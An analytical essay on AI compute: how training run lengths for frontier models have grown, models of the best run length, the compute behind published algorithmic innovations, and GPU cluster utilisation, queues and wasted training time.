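Epoch AI calculated each factor's contribution by taking logarithms, which turn the product of the factors into a sum. A factor's share is its logarithm divided by that sum.

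| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.344 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Total | 3.65× | 1.294 | 100% |

If run lengths had stayed constant, training time would have contributed nothing to the growth in compute, instead of about a third on a logarithmic scale. Compute would then have grown by a factor of 1.41 × 1.69, or about 2.4, each year. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of almost 13.

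The estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's 10th-to-90th percentile interval for yearly growth in training time runs from 1.37-fold to 1.71-fold, so even the low end implies that runs got longer. The three factors multiply to 3.65, which is lower than Epoch's direct estimate of 4.17 for the growth in compute, because different models lack data for each factor. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data, which would account for only 7 percent of the growth in compute.

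The constant-duration claim therefore fails for the largest models, whose training runs got longer because compute per run grew faster than the hardware could supply it in a fixed time. The number of chips also grew faster than their speed, so the size of these runs depended more on what developers were willing to spend than on better chips. This differs from the simple model, in which one researcher has one machine that gets faster.

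### The longest worthwhile run

A training run cannot usefully keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) made this argument half-jokingly about scientific computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on current machines finishes earliest if it starts at once, but a longer one finishes earlier if the researcher waits for faster machines. If a job would take 41.2 months today, the researcher can wait a year, buy a new computer and still finish about three months sooner.

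Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the idea to AI. In their model, a developer has a fixed budget and has to finish training by time *T*. The developer buys chips at time *S* and trains on them until the deadline. The compute that a dollar buys per year of use grows exponentially at rate *g*, so at time *S* it is *H*₀*e*^(*gS*), where *H*₀ is its value at time zero. By the deadline, each dollar has bought

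*F* = *H*₀*e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

The first part grows if the developer waits, and the second part shrinks. To find the best starting time, take the derivative with respect to *S* and set it to zero:

*H*₀*e*^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0, which gives *T* − *S* = 1/*g*.

For a run of length *L*, waiting slightly longer to start improves the hardware at a rate of *g* a year but uses up the remaining time at a rate of 1/*L* a year. The two effects balance when *L* = 1/*g*, so this is the best run length.

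Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that GPU performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. This makes the growth rate *g* equal to ln(2)/2.46, or 0.281 per year, and the best run length 1/*g*, or 3.56 years (about 43 months). For the same money and end date, a one-year run would get 42 percent less compute because it leaves too little time for training, and a six-year run would get 15 percent less because its chips would be so old.

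The starting level of hardware, *H*₀, does not affect the best length for a training run. A developer whose chips are all ten times better should still train for 43 months, using ten times as much compute. The constant-duration claim holds, as it does in the simple model, but here the best run becomes shorter if hardware starts to improve faster.

Better algorithms give the developer another reason to wait, assuming that the developer has to choose the training method at the start. If algorithms and hardware both improve exponentially, their rates add up. Epoch AI later estimated that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors are the yearly rates, 0.30 and 1.10, so

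best length = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

This result depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates it at 2-fold to 6-fold a year. With hardware progress unchanged, the best length for a training run is about 12 months at the low end of that range and less than 6 months at the high end.

A growing budget is another reason to wait. The table shows the results for different combinations. All but the last use the 2022 estimates, which include algorithmic progress of about 1.7-fold a year.

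| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 43 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 15 months |
| Hardware and budget | 1.31 | 9 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, later estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

A growing budget affects the best run length less if the developer can add chips during the run as money comes in. With hardware progress alone, the developer then gains nothing by waiting for a larger budget, and the best length is again 43 months. With algorithmic progress as well, a growing budget still shortens the best run, from 15 months to the 10.2 months Sevilla and colleagues calculated in a 2026 update. This is because more of the compute comes late in the run, so the developer loses less by starting later with a better training method. Epoch AI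 left budgets out of its later estimate because it thinks their effect may be limited now that developers can add newly bought chips during a run with some engineering effort.

### How developers choose a run length

The 2023 study tested this model and concluded, with more than 95 percent confidence, that it did not describe how researchers had chosen run lengths. In the model, developers buy the most cost-effective chips available, but the average GPU in the data was about two and a half years old. Older chips gave these developers roughly half as much computing speed per dollar as the best ones available. If developers had been trading hardware quality for run length, longer runs would also have used worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year, but this was true only in 2016, which had four data points.

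New chips also come out only about every one to two years. Most training runs are much shorter than that, so delaying the start by a few weeks usually doesn't give the developer a better chip to buy.

The study's other test concerned compute per dollar. If developers had chosen the run lengths that maximise it, longer runs would not have consistently got more compute per dollar than shorter ones. They got much more, and among runs of more than 100 hours, the relationship between length and compute per dollar had an *R*² of 0.85. This is partly because the study counted the full purchase price of the GPUs towards each run, however briefly the run used them. In practice, the owner can reuse the GPUs or rent them out afterwards. This counts against the model too, because a developer who can reuse chips has less reason to keep them on one run for years.

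The students also emailed many researchers, but many did not reply, and many of those who did could not share details. Their main informants were members of the online community of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. They said hardware and software progress was too unpredictable for researchers to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. This evidence comes from a small group and is partly second-hand, but it fits the data on old GPUs.

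Sevilla and colleagues anticipated the objection that laboratories don't plan this way. They argued that the laboratory with the largest model at any time will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not it planned this. The six largest runs on Epoch AI's list don't show this effect, at least under the later estimates, because they lasted about three months instead of the best length of 8.6 months. Under those estimates, a 90-day run gets about two-thirds of the effective compute of the best run ending on the same date. Losing the other third may be reasonable, since the chips are free for other work during the other five and a half months.

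The model does better as an upper limit. The 2023 study's six-month run was longer than the strictest limit it tested, 5.4 months, but consistent with the others. In a later comment on the study, someone at Epoch AI still expected a limit of about a year to hold, but thought that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later.

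Arcee AI designed its Trinity Large model to fit a time limit, much like Gustafson's engineers. The company wrote in its account of the model that it could pay for just over 30 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. It therefore chose a design that would train quickly, with only a small share of the parameters active for each token, and finished the main training run in 33 days. With faster GPUs and the same 30 days, Arcee could presumably have trained a larger model or used more data. But the limit came from its budget, so cheaper GPUs might have led it to rent them for longer.

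### Whether runs are still getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that if frontier runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Using this figure instead of 1.35 lowers the limit to about 8 months.

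It is unclear whether frontier runs still follow this trend. GPT-3 trained for 15 days in 2020, and growth of 1.4-fold a year from that point predicts about 74 days for Grok 3, which actually took 90. But the same growth rate starting from GPT-4's 95 days predicts about 180 days for Grok 3, twice the actual length. Most of the lengthening since 2020 may therefore have happened before 2023, with the largest runs staying at about three months for the next two years, though six runs are too few to be sure.

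Public data since then are sparse. Epoch AI's list has 30 runs published in 2022 but only three from 2025, the latest from July, and none of more than 10²⁵ FLOP after Grok 3. *Trends in AI* still lists longer training as one of three sources of growth in frontier compute since 2020, but this covers the whole period, not 2026 in particular. Trinity Large and MAI-Base-1 had shorter runs than the frontier models of 2023 to 2025, but Grok 3 used about 260 and 56 times as much compute as they did, respectively, so their lengths are weak evidence about the largest runs of 2026.

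The run lengths in the table also cover a shrinking share of the training work. Developers now often follow the main run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Arcee's 33-day figure excludes this stage, and the company wrote that its competitors' reinforcement learning runs last for months. Total training time could therefore grow even if the main run stays at three months or gets shorter.

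If training time stops growing, developers will need more or faster chips to keep compute growing at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that compute for frontier models had grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. If every run had lasted one year on the hardware its developer used, compute would have grown about 3.2-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But the compute used for frontier training cannot grow faster than the world's stock of chips indefinitely.

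## How much compute published research experiments use

Papers that introduce new methods are better evidence about research experiments than final training runs, because many of these papers list the models the team trained and the chips it used. Barnett (2025) used such papers in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* to estimate the compute behind 36 innovations in pretraining. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large collection of text.

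### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, started from Meta's Llama 3 and from DeepSeek-V3, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, together with three earlier models that the two developers had built on. For each method the developers used, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities:

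- The total FLOP of the paper's experiments. Barnett estimated the compute for every model the team trained for the paper and added these figures up. For the Transformer, the total includes ablations, in which researchers change one part of a design at a time to see what it contributes.
- The hardware capacity, meaning the combined peak speed of the team's chips, in TFLOP/s (10¹² operations a second). The Transformer team used one machine with eight GPUs.

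Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are ways to do the same arithmetic faster or across more chips, so a few training steps are enough to test them, though often on a large cluster.

Among the other innovations, total FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in hardware capacity on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from teams using more expensive hardware.

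The speed of each chip has grown faster than speed per dollar. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most relevant to AI, doubled every 1.43 years, or about 1.6-fold a year. Release prices doubled roughly every five years. A team that kept the same number of chips but always had the newest would therefore have got most of the growth in Barnett's data. But memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the size of model that fits on those chips would have grown much more slowly than their speed.

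The compute used in these experiments also grew more slowly than the compute used to train the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that the latter grew about 4.2-fold a year, which is above the top of Barnett's interval. At these rates, the compute used in the published research behind an innovation falls by about 40 percent a year relative to that used to train the largest models. The biggest total in the catalogue, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 1 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

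This counts against the strict form of the constant-count claim, in which every useful experiment has to grow in step with the frontier. But Barnett looked only at the research that introduced each method. Developers may have repeated the tests at much larger scale before using a method in a final training run, and the totals would omit most of those tests.

### How long the experiments would take at peak speed

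Barnett did not estimate how long the experiments took. Dividing a paper's total FLOP by its hardware capacity gives a rough answer: the time all its experiments would have taken one after another, with every chip running at peak speed. For the Transformer,

4.00 × 10¹⁹ FLOP / (8.48 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) ≈ 472,000 seconds, or 5.5 days.

Barnett's catalogue has both figures for 15 innovations. In the table, "attention" means the step where a Transformer relates each token to the others.

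| Innovation | What it changes | Date | Total FLOP | Peak TFLOP/s | Days at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | How to split text into tokens | Aug 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 4.6 |
| Transformer | Network design | Jun 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 5.5 |
| AdamW | Rule for adjusting parameters | Nov 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | 0.6 |
| GPipe | Spreads layers over chips | Nov 2018 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 16,189 | 1.3 |
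| Tensor parallelism | Splits each layer over chips | Sep 2019 | 7.0 × 10²² | 64,000 | 12.6 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales signals between layers | Oct 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 10.6 |
| Line-level de-duplication | Removes repeated lines from web text | Nov 2019 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2,000 | 16.0 |
| SwiGLU | Function inside each layer | Feb 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1,440 | 4.5 |
| Rotary position embedding | How to encode word order | Feb 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 1.1 |
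| Memory-saving attention | Memory needed for attention | Dec 2021 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 123 | 0.2 |
| FlashAttention | Speed of attention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 2.8 |
| LLM.int8() | 8-bit arithmetic for running models | Aug 2022 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,248 | 12.9 |
| Grouped-query attention | Cost of attention when running models | May 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | 10.0 |
| Context parallelism | Splits long texts over chips | Oct 2023 | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 | 0.03 |
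| FP8-LM | 8-bit arithmetic for training | Oct 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15,824 | 79 |

The FlashAttention team had 112 times the hardware capacity of the byte-pair encoding team. The byte-pair encoding experiments took 4.6 days and would have taken about an hour on the FlashAttention team's hardware. But the FlashAttention team did 69 times as much computation, so its experiments took 2.8 days.

The times for all 15 innovations range from 40 minutes to 79 days, with a median of 4.6 days. The median is 5.5 days for the seven innovations up to 2019 and 3.7 days for the eight later ones. In a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the times, they fall by 5 percent a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 41 percent fall to a 54 percent rise. The data are consistent with the constant-duration claim, but also with times that steadily lengthen or shorten at a moderate rate.

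The result also depends on which papers are included. Five of the 15 innovations are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could test them without training a model to the end. For the other ten, the same fit shows times growing 1.3-fold a year, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.9. Dividing Barnett's overall growth rates, 2.53 by 2.14, also suggests some lengthening, but those two rates come from different sets of papers. The catalogue has no hardware figures for its eight innovations from 2024, which include five of the seven that used more than 10²³ FLOP. If these large experiments took longer than the earlier ones, the table would not show it.

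### Reasons to distrust the durations

Real experiments take longer than they would at peak speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimated how long it would take to train several well-known models on hardware that universities have. For Pythia, a family of language models, the estimate with default software settings was about six times the time calculated from peak speed. If the same factor applied, the median of 4.6 days would become about four weeks.

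The Transformer paper allows a more direct check. By Epoch AI's figures, its main 3.5-day training run reached about 29 percent of the machine's peak speed. At that rate, all the paper's experiments would have taken 19 days on the same machine, so the main run used less than a fifth of the total compute.

If every paper's total time is understated by the same factor, the trend is still right. A change in the number of runs per paper is a bigger problem, because a team that replaced one ten-day run with ten one-day runs would have the same total even though each experiment was much shorter. The constant-duration claim is about single experiments, so these totals can test it only if the number of runs per paper stayed about the same.

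For some papers, the hardware figure probably doesn't match the FLOP figure. The 40 minutes for context parallelism may mean the team tested the method briefly on a large cluster and did the rest of its work on fewer chips. FP8-LM probably used more chips than it lists. The listed hardware is equivalent to about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, on which the experiments would have taken about eight months at a third of peak speed.

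The totals also leave out failed and preliminary experiments, which Barnett thinks may have used a lot of compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) compared the number of GPUs stated in 140 papers with the number the first authors reported in a survey. The first authors reported more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of cases and fewer in 15 percent. Respondents' comments suggested that some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper. A constant share of unreported compute would not affect Barnett's growth rates, but it is unclear whether the share has been constant.

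Part of the growth may reflect a shift from university to company research. Companies usually have more chips, so such a shift would raise the average even if neither group enlarged its experiments. Universities produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020 and one of the eight from 2024. Barnett also notes that developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, had developed 5 of the 17 innovations that the catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3.

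### A 1989 experiment on a modern laptop

People rarely repeat an old experiment at its original size on new hardware. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy wrote a new version and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

Karpathy then used some of the extra speed to improve the network. With newer training methods and about four times as much training, its error rate on test images fell from 4.1 percent to 1.6 percent. On the 1989 workstation, this longer run would have taken almost 12 days. He expected further large gains to require a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

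The rerun also shows why faster hardware favours larger experiments. When Karpathy ran the original training on an A100, a data-centre GPU, it was slower than on the laptop because the network was too small to keep the chip busy and learned from one image at a time. He thought processing the whole dataset at once would probably give another 100-fold speedup, but this would change the training method. A researcher who reruns an old experiment unchanged may therefore not get the full benefit of a new chip.

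The 1989 network took three days to train, close to the times in the table for 2015 to 2023. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it was important.

### Whether the experiments needed so much compute

A research experiment is padded if the researchers could have reached the same conclusions with less compute. Barnett came close to asking whether experiments are padded when he studied whether governments could slow AI progress by capping researchers' compute.

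About half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which is a small amount by the standards of the largest models. About half also fit under a hardware cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the development of better methods.

These counts don't show whether the other half needed to be so large. Barnett describes the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because some experiments are missing, but not on the compute they needed, because they could probably have used less. Under a cap, researchers would have reason to run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier. But a real cap would also apply to failed attempts and the earlier research behind each paper, which the totals leave out.

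Caps would also have affected recent work more than older work. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used at least 6 × 10²² FLOP, and only one from before 2022 did. Barnett projected that by 2028 the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 10⁶ TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, and that caps at those levels might slow progress. At peak speed, that hardware would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so the projection implies that experiments would take about as long as before but use far more hardware.

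Two ideas appear in the catalogue twice because DeepSeek tested them again:

- Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. The original research in July 2022 used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's test in June 2024 used 8.6 × 10²², or 1.3 times as much. At the catalogue's average growth rate, the increase would have been almost sixfold.
- Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens at once. The original research used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in April 2024, and DeepSeek used less than half as much eight months later.

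In these two cases, neither second team enlarged the test in line with the general trend. Two cases are little evidence, but some of the growth in the catalogue may come from researchers studying different kinds of methods rather than running larger tests of the same kind of method.

A team can also use more GPU time than an experiment needs by running it inefficiently. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues searched for the best software settings and estimated that four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. The model, data and number of training steps stayed the same, so the saving came from using the chips more efficiently. The estimate is probably optimistic, because they extrapolated from a few training steps and 18 days is almost exactly how long four A100s would take at peak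 speed.

### Ordinary papers and university clusters

Barnett's catalogue contains only methods that succeeded. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader group of 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, Chen, Bao and colleagues calculated the peak speed of the largest set of GPUs it mentioned. The median rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, or 1.7-fold a year. The 2025 figure equals the peak speed of four A100s.

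Most of the growth came from newer chips and moderately sized set-ups. The share of papers that used one or two GPUs fell from 50 to 36 percent, while set-ups of three to eight became more common. Only 12 percent of papers in 2025 used nine or more. Hao and colleagues similarly found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that researchers adapt to many tasks, used a median of four GPUs, and that this changed little between 2022 and 2024. The teams behind these papers resemble the researcher in the simple model more than the developers of the largest models do.

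The conference papers rarely give enough information to tell whether their authors ran larger experiments or finished sooner. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that named their GPUs and found that only 38 percent gave any information about how much the GPUs were used, and that this information was too varied in form to compare. The share of papers that gave both the type and number of GPUs also rose over the period, from about 15 to 49 percent, so some of the rise in the median may come from a change in which teams reported these details.

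They also measured whether papers with more hardware were cited more. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, ten times the GPU capacity was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher, relative to papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding GPU capacity to the statistical model explained only another 0.4 percent of the variation. This suggests that extra hardware usually brings little extra recognition, but citations are a crude measure of how much people learned from an experiment, and a team with more GPUs may not have run larger experiments.

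University researchers often have limited time on GPUs as well as too few of them. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for an experiment. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of all respondents, 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still used this survey to describe academic access to compute. If a university replaces its GPUs with faster ones and keeps the same time limits, its researchers can run larger experiments in the same number of days.

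Two-thirds of respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower out of 5, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted to. Khandelwal and colleagues inferred that most would run experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware. This fits the full-use claim, at least for universities. However, the survey reached people through social media and word of mouth, so it may have attracted those with complaints. Some respondents may also have wanted shorter queues more than larger experiments. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines.

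## Whether laboratories and clusters use all the compute they have

Many academic researchers would run more experiments if they had more hardware, but they may still leave some of their current hardware idle. Logs from clusters, which are groups of connected computers that many people share, give more direct evidence. Users submit jobs, such as training runs, tests of finished models or quick checks that a program works, and a scheduler decides when each job starts and on which chips. The logs record how long each job waited, how many chips it held and for how long.

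### Job lengths and GPU time

Several companies and laboratories have released logs from large clusters. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers Philly, a Microsoft cluster. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers Helios, which belongs to the Chinese AI company SenseTime. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) covers Alibaba's PAI. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Seren and Kalos, two clusters in Acme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre. The most recent of these logs comes from ASI, a much larger Alibaba cluster described in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

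| Cluster | Year of data | GPUs | Mean GPUs per job | Median GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | 2017 | 2,490 | 1.9 | 48% |
| Helios | 2020 | 6,416 | 3.7 | not available |
| PAI | 2020 | 6,742 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Acme | 2023 | 4,704 | 6.3 | 97% (Seren), 99% (Kalos) |
| ASI | 2025 | 155,410 | 11.0 | not reported |

Utilisation in this table is the share of time a GPU was running any work at all. PAI's mean number of GPUs per job is below one because its users could request part of a GPU.

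Between 2017 and 2023, jobs grew to use more GPUs and became much shorter. The average job on Philly lasted 12.8 times as long as the average job on Acme, where the median was two minutes. Part of the difference may arise because Philly's scheduler retried failed jobs and counted all the attempts as one job. Hu and colleagues found that counting each attempt separately cuts Philly's average from 7.9 hours to 4.8. If the 12.8 figure is based on the longer average, counting attempts separately would reduce it to about 8.

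Taken at face value, a fall of that size contradicts the constant-duration claim. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* suggests four reasons for it, without estimating how much each contributed:

- GPUs and the networks between them became faster.
- Users requested more GPUs for each job.
- Developing a language model involves many short jobs, such as evaluations, which test a model on a set of benchmark questions.
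- About 40 percent of jobs failed, often soon after they started.

Faster hardware and larger requests would mean researchers finished comparable work sooner, which counts against the claim that experiments grow to fill the available compute. Evaluations and early failures lower the average duration without making any experiment shorter.

The average length of a cluster's jobs depends heavily on the mix of jobs it runs. On Kalos, evaluations made up 92.9 percent of jobs but used only 0.8 percent of GPU time, which is the number of GPUs a job holds multiplied by how long it holds them. Pretraining made up 3.2 percent of jobs and used 94 percent of GPU time. The average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation. If the laboratory had evaluated its models twice as often, the average job would have been much shorter, even though pretraining would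 still have used over 90 percent of the GPU time.

Pretraining jobs were also shorter than the training runs they belonged to, because developers usually restarted a failed run from its last saved state as a new job. One run could therefore appear in the log as many jobs. Fewer than 5 percent of jobs lasted more than a day.

The same imbalance appears in newer data. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single medical language-model project used in 2024 and 2025. Jobs on more than 128 GPUs were 3.3 percent of all jobs but took 73.3 percent of GPU time. Most jobs finished within tens of minutes, but 13.6 percent of those on 136 to 256 GPUs ran for more than a week.

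Jobs have not become steadily shorter everywhere. The median job on ASI lasted five hours, mainly because the cluster also runs finished models for Alibaba's customers, and those jobs run for long periods. The ASI data exclude the pretraining of the largest models, which runs on separate clusters. Neither Acme's two minutes nor ASI's five hours is a good estimate of how long a research experiment takes.

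Large jobs can take up most of a cluster's GPU time. Single-GPU jobs used over 68 percent of GPU time on PAI and less than 2 percent on Acme's two clusters. This fits the idea that developers use additional hardware for larger runs, although PAI served a general mix of users and Acme's clusters were used only to develop language models. Acme's pretraining category also doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

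### What a busy GPU is doing

A GPU can count as busy while most of it does nothing. Acme's 97 to 99 percent, which seems to strongly support the full-use claim, and PAI's 4 percent, which seems to refute it, therefore don't measure how much of each GPU was in use. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and the usual monitoring tool reports the whole GPU as busy if a program is running on any of them. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) notes that a job using one of the 108 processors on an A100 could appear to have 100 percent utilisation.

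A stricter measure is the average share of a GPU's processors that are active. Its median was about 40 percent on Acme's clusters and about 20 percent on PAI. Philly's GPUs could report only whether any processor was active, so Jeon and colleagues describe their figure, a mean of 52 percent for GPUs allocated to jobs, as an upper bound.

An active processor may still be waiting for data. When Konishi and colleagues ran a standard training benchmark on 512 GPUs, the GPU they profiled was idle 2.7 percent of the time and communicating with other GPUs another 19.3 percent. Yet the run achieved only 41 percent of the peak arithmetic rate.

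Google keeps these losses apart. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, measure the efficiency of the company's TPUs, its own AI chips, as a product of three shares:

efficiency = scheduling × runtime × program.

The scheduling share is the fraction of chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need. The runtime share is the fraction of that time in which jobs make progress they keep, which excludes start-up time and work lost in a crash. The program share is the time the computation would take at the chips' peak speed, divided by the time it actually takes. Overall efficiency is the product of the three. If the shares were 95, 90 and 50 percent, for example, overall efficiency would be about 43 percent, even though jobs would hold nearly every chip.

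The claim that laboratories and clusters use all their compute is mostly about the scheduling share, which was above 95 percent for jobs of every size in Google's fleet. This is the best evidence for the claim from any of these clusters. However, the fleet also runs finished models, so the figure doesn't establish that researchers alone would have filled it. The share of jobs using the largest numbers of chips also grew over one year.

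### Idle chips and long queues

Elsewhere, many chips are idle while jobs wait for them. Power readings at Acme suggested that around 30 percent of GPUs were idle. Median utilisation could still be 97 to 99 percent because most readings were close to either 0 or 100. Evaluation jobs waited longest, even though they were short and needed few GPUs, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining.

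Idle GPUs can also be too scattered across servers for a waiting job to use. If a job takes two GPUs in a server that has eight, a job that needs a whole server can't use the other six. When two-thirds of Philly's GPUs were allocated to jobs, fewer than 4.5 percent of its servers were completely empty. Jeon and colleagues attributed about 80 percent of the waiting time of multi-GPU jobs to this fragmentation and the rest to groups using up their quotas.

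Large jobs are the hardest to fit onto free GPUs. Li and colleagues calculated that ASI's free A100s could have run eight 128-GPU jobs if each job could use GPUs anywhere in the cluster, but not even one if a job's GPUs had to share a network switch for faster communication. Some of ASI's GPUs were also idle because their servers had no free CPUs.

University clusters have similar problems. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 GPUs at Princeton for ten days in the autumn of 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several, even though average utilisation was 29 percent by the stricter measure. Completely idle jobs took only 2.8 percent of the reserved GPU time. But users reserved whole GPUs for jobs that needed only a small part of one, and half the jobs used less than 5 percent of their GPU's processors on average.

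*DeepShare* (2026) reports average utilisation of 19.8 percent on a university cluster with 219 GPUs. Utilisation was low partly because research groups submitted most of their jobs during the day, leaving GPUs idle at night. The groups also had fixed monthly quotas, and a burst of jobs could use up a group's quota and leave others waiting.

When jobs queue while chips sit idle, that is evidence against the literal claim that clusters use all their compute, but it also suggests that users want more compute than the scheduler gives them. The claim is more plausible as a description of demand than of actual use. Not every queue reflects unmet demand for larger experiments, though, since a better scheduler could shorten many of these queues without new hardware.

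Alibaba's experience suggests that people find work for spare capacity when it is cheap. Its departments reserved extra GPUs for busy periods and breakdowns, and high-priority jobs held only 68 percent of ASI's capacity. The company offered the unused GPUs at a discount to low-priority jobs, which lost them if a high-priority job needed them. The share of capacity held by jobs rose to 93 percent. Much of the additional work was running models in bulk, for instance to evaluate them or generate data, so the increase isn't evidence that researchers enlarged their experiments.

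Paris Smaragdis, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told IT Brew that students who work with language models are a bit like gases, because they fill whatever space they get. His college now puts short experiments on one cluster and long training jobs on another, so that a few users cannot take up the whole system. His comparison was a joke and reflects one professor's impression, but it is close to Parkinson's remark.

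### Cancelled jobs and unnecessary training

A busy cluster may also be doing work that nobody uses. On Philly, jobs that failed or that users stopped took about 55 percent of GPU time. On Acme, completed jobs used only 20 to 30 percent of GPU resources.

Many cancelled jobs were probably useful. In the Japanese medical project, cancelled jobs took 73.5 percent of GPU time, while failed jobs took 0.3 percent. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers rarely know in advance how long a model needs to train, so they set a generous limit, watch the model's error and cancel the run when the error stops falling.

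Philly's logs contain better evidence of padding. Jeon and colleagues could track the training error in about 2,500 jobs, less than 3 percent of the total. Around three-quarters of those that finished came within 0.1 percent of their lowest error in the first 40 percent of their passes through the training data (epochs). On average, finished jobs used 62 percent of their GPU time for the last 0.1 percent of improvement. Jeon and colleagues concluded that users could save a lot of GPU time by stopping jobs earlier.

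This resembles Parkinson's example of the elderly lady and her postcard. But about 80 percent of the finished jobs reached their lowest error only at the end of training, so stopping earlier would have left them with a higher error. Error on the training data also doesn't measure how well a model handles new data, and a small improvement may matter to a company that uses the model. The data are from 2017 and cover few jobs, so the share of wasted training today could be very different.

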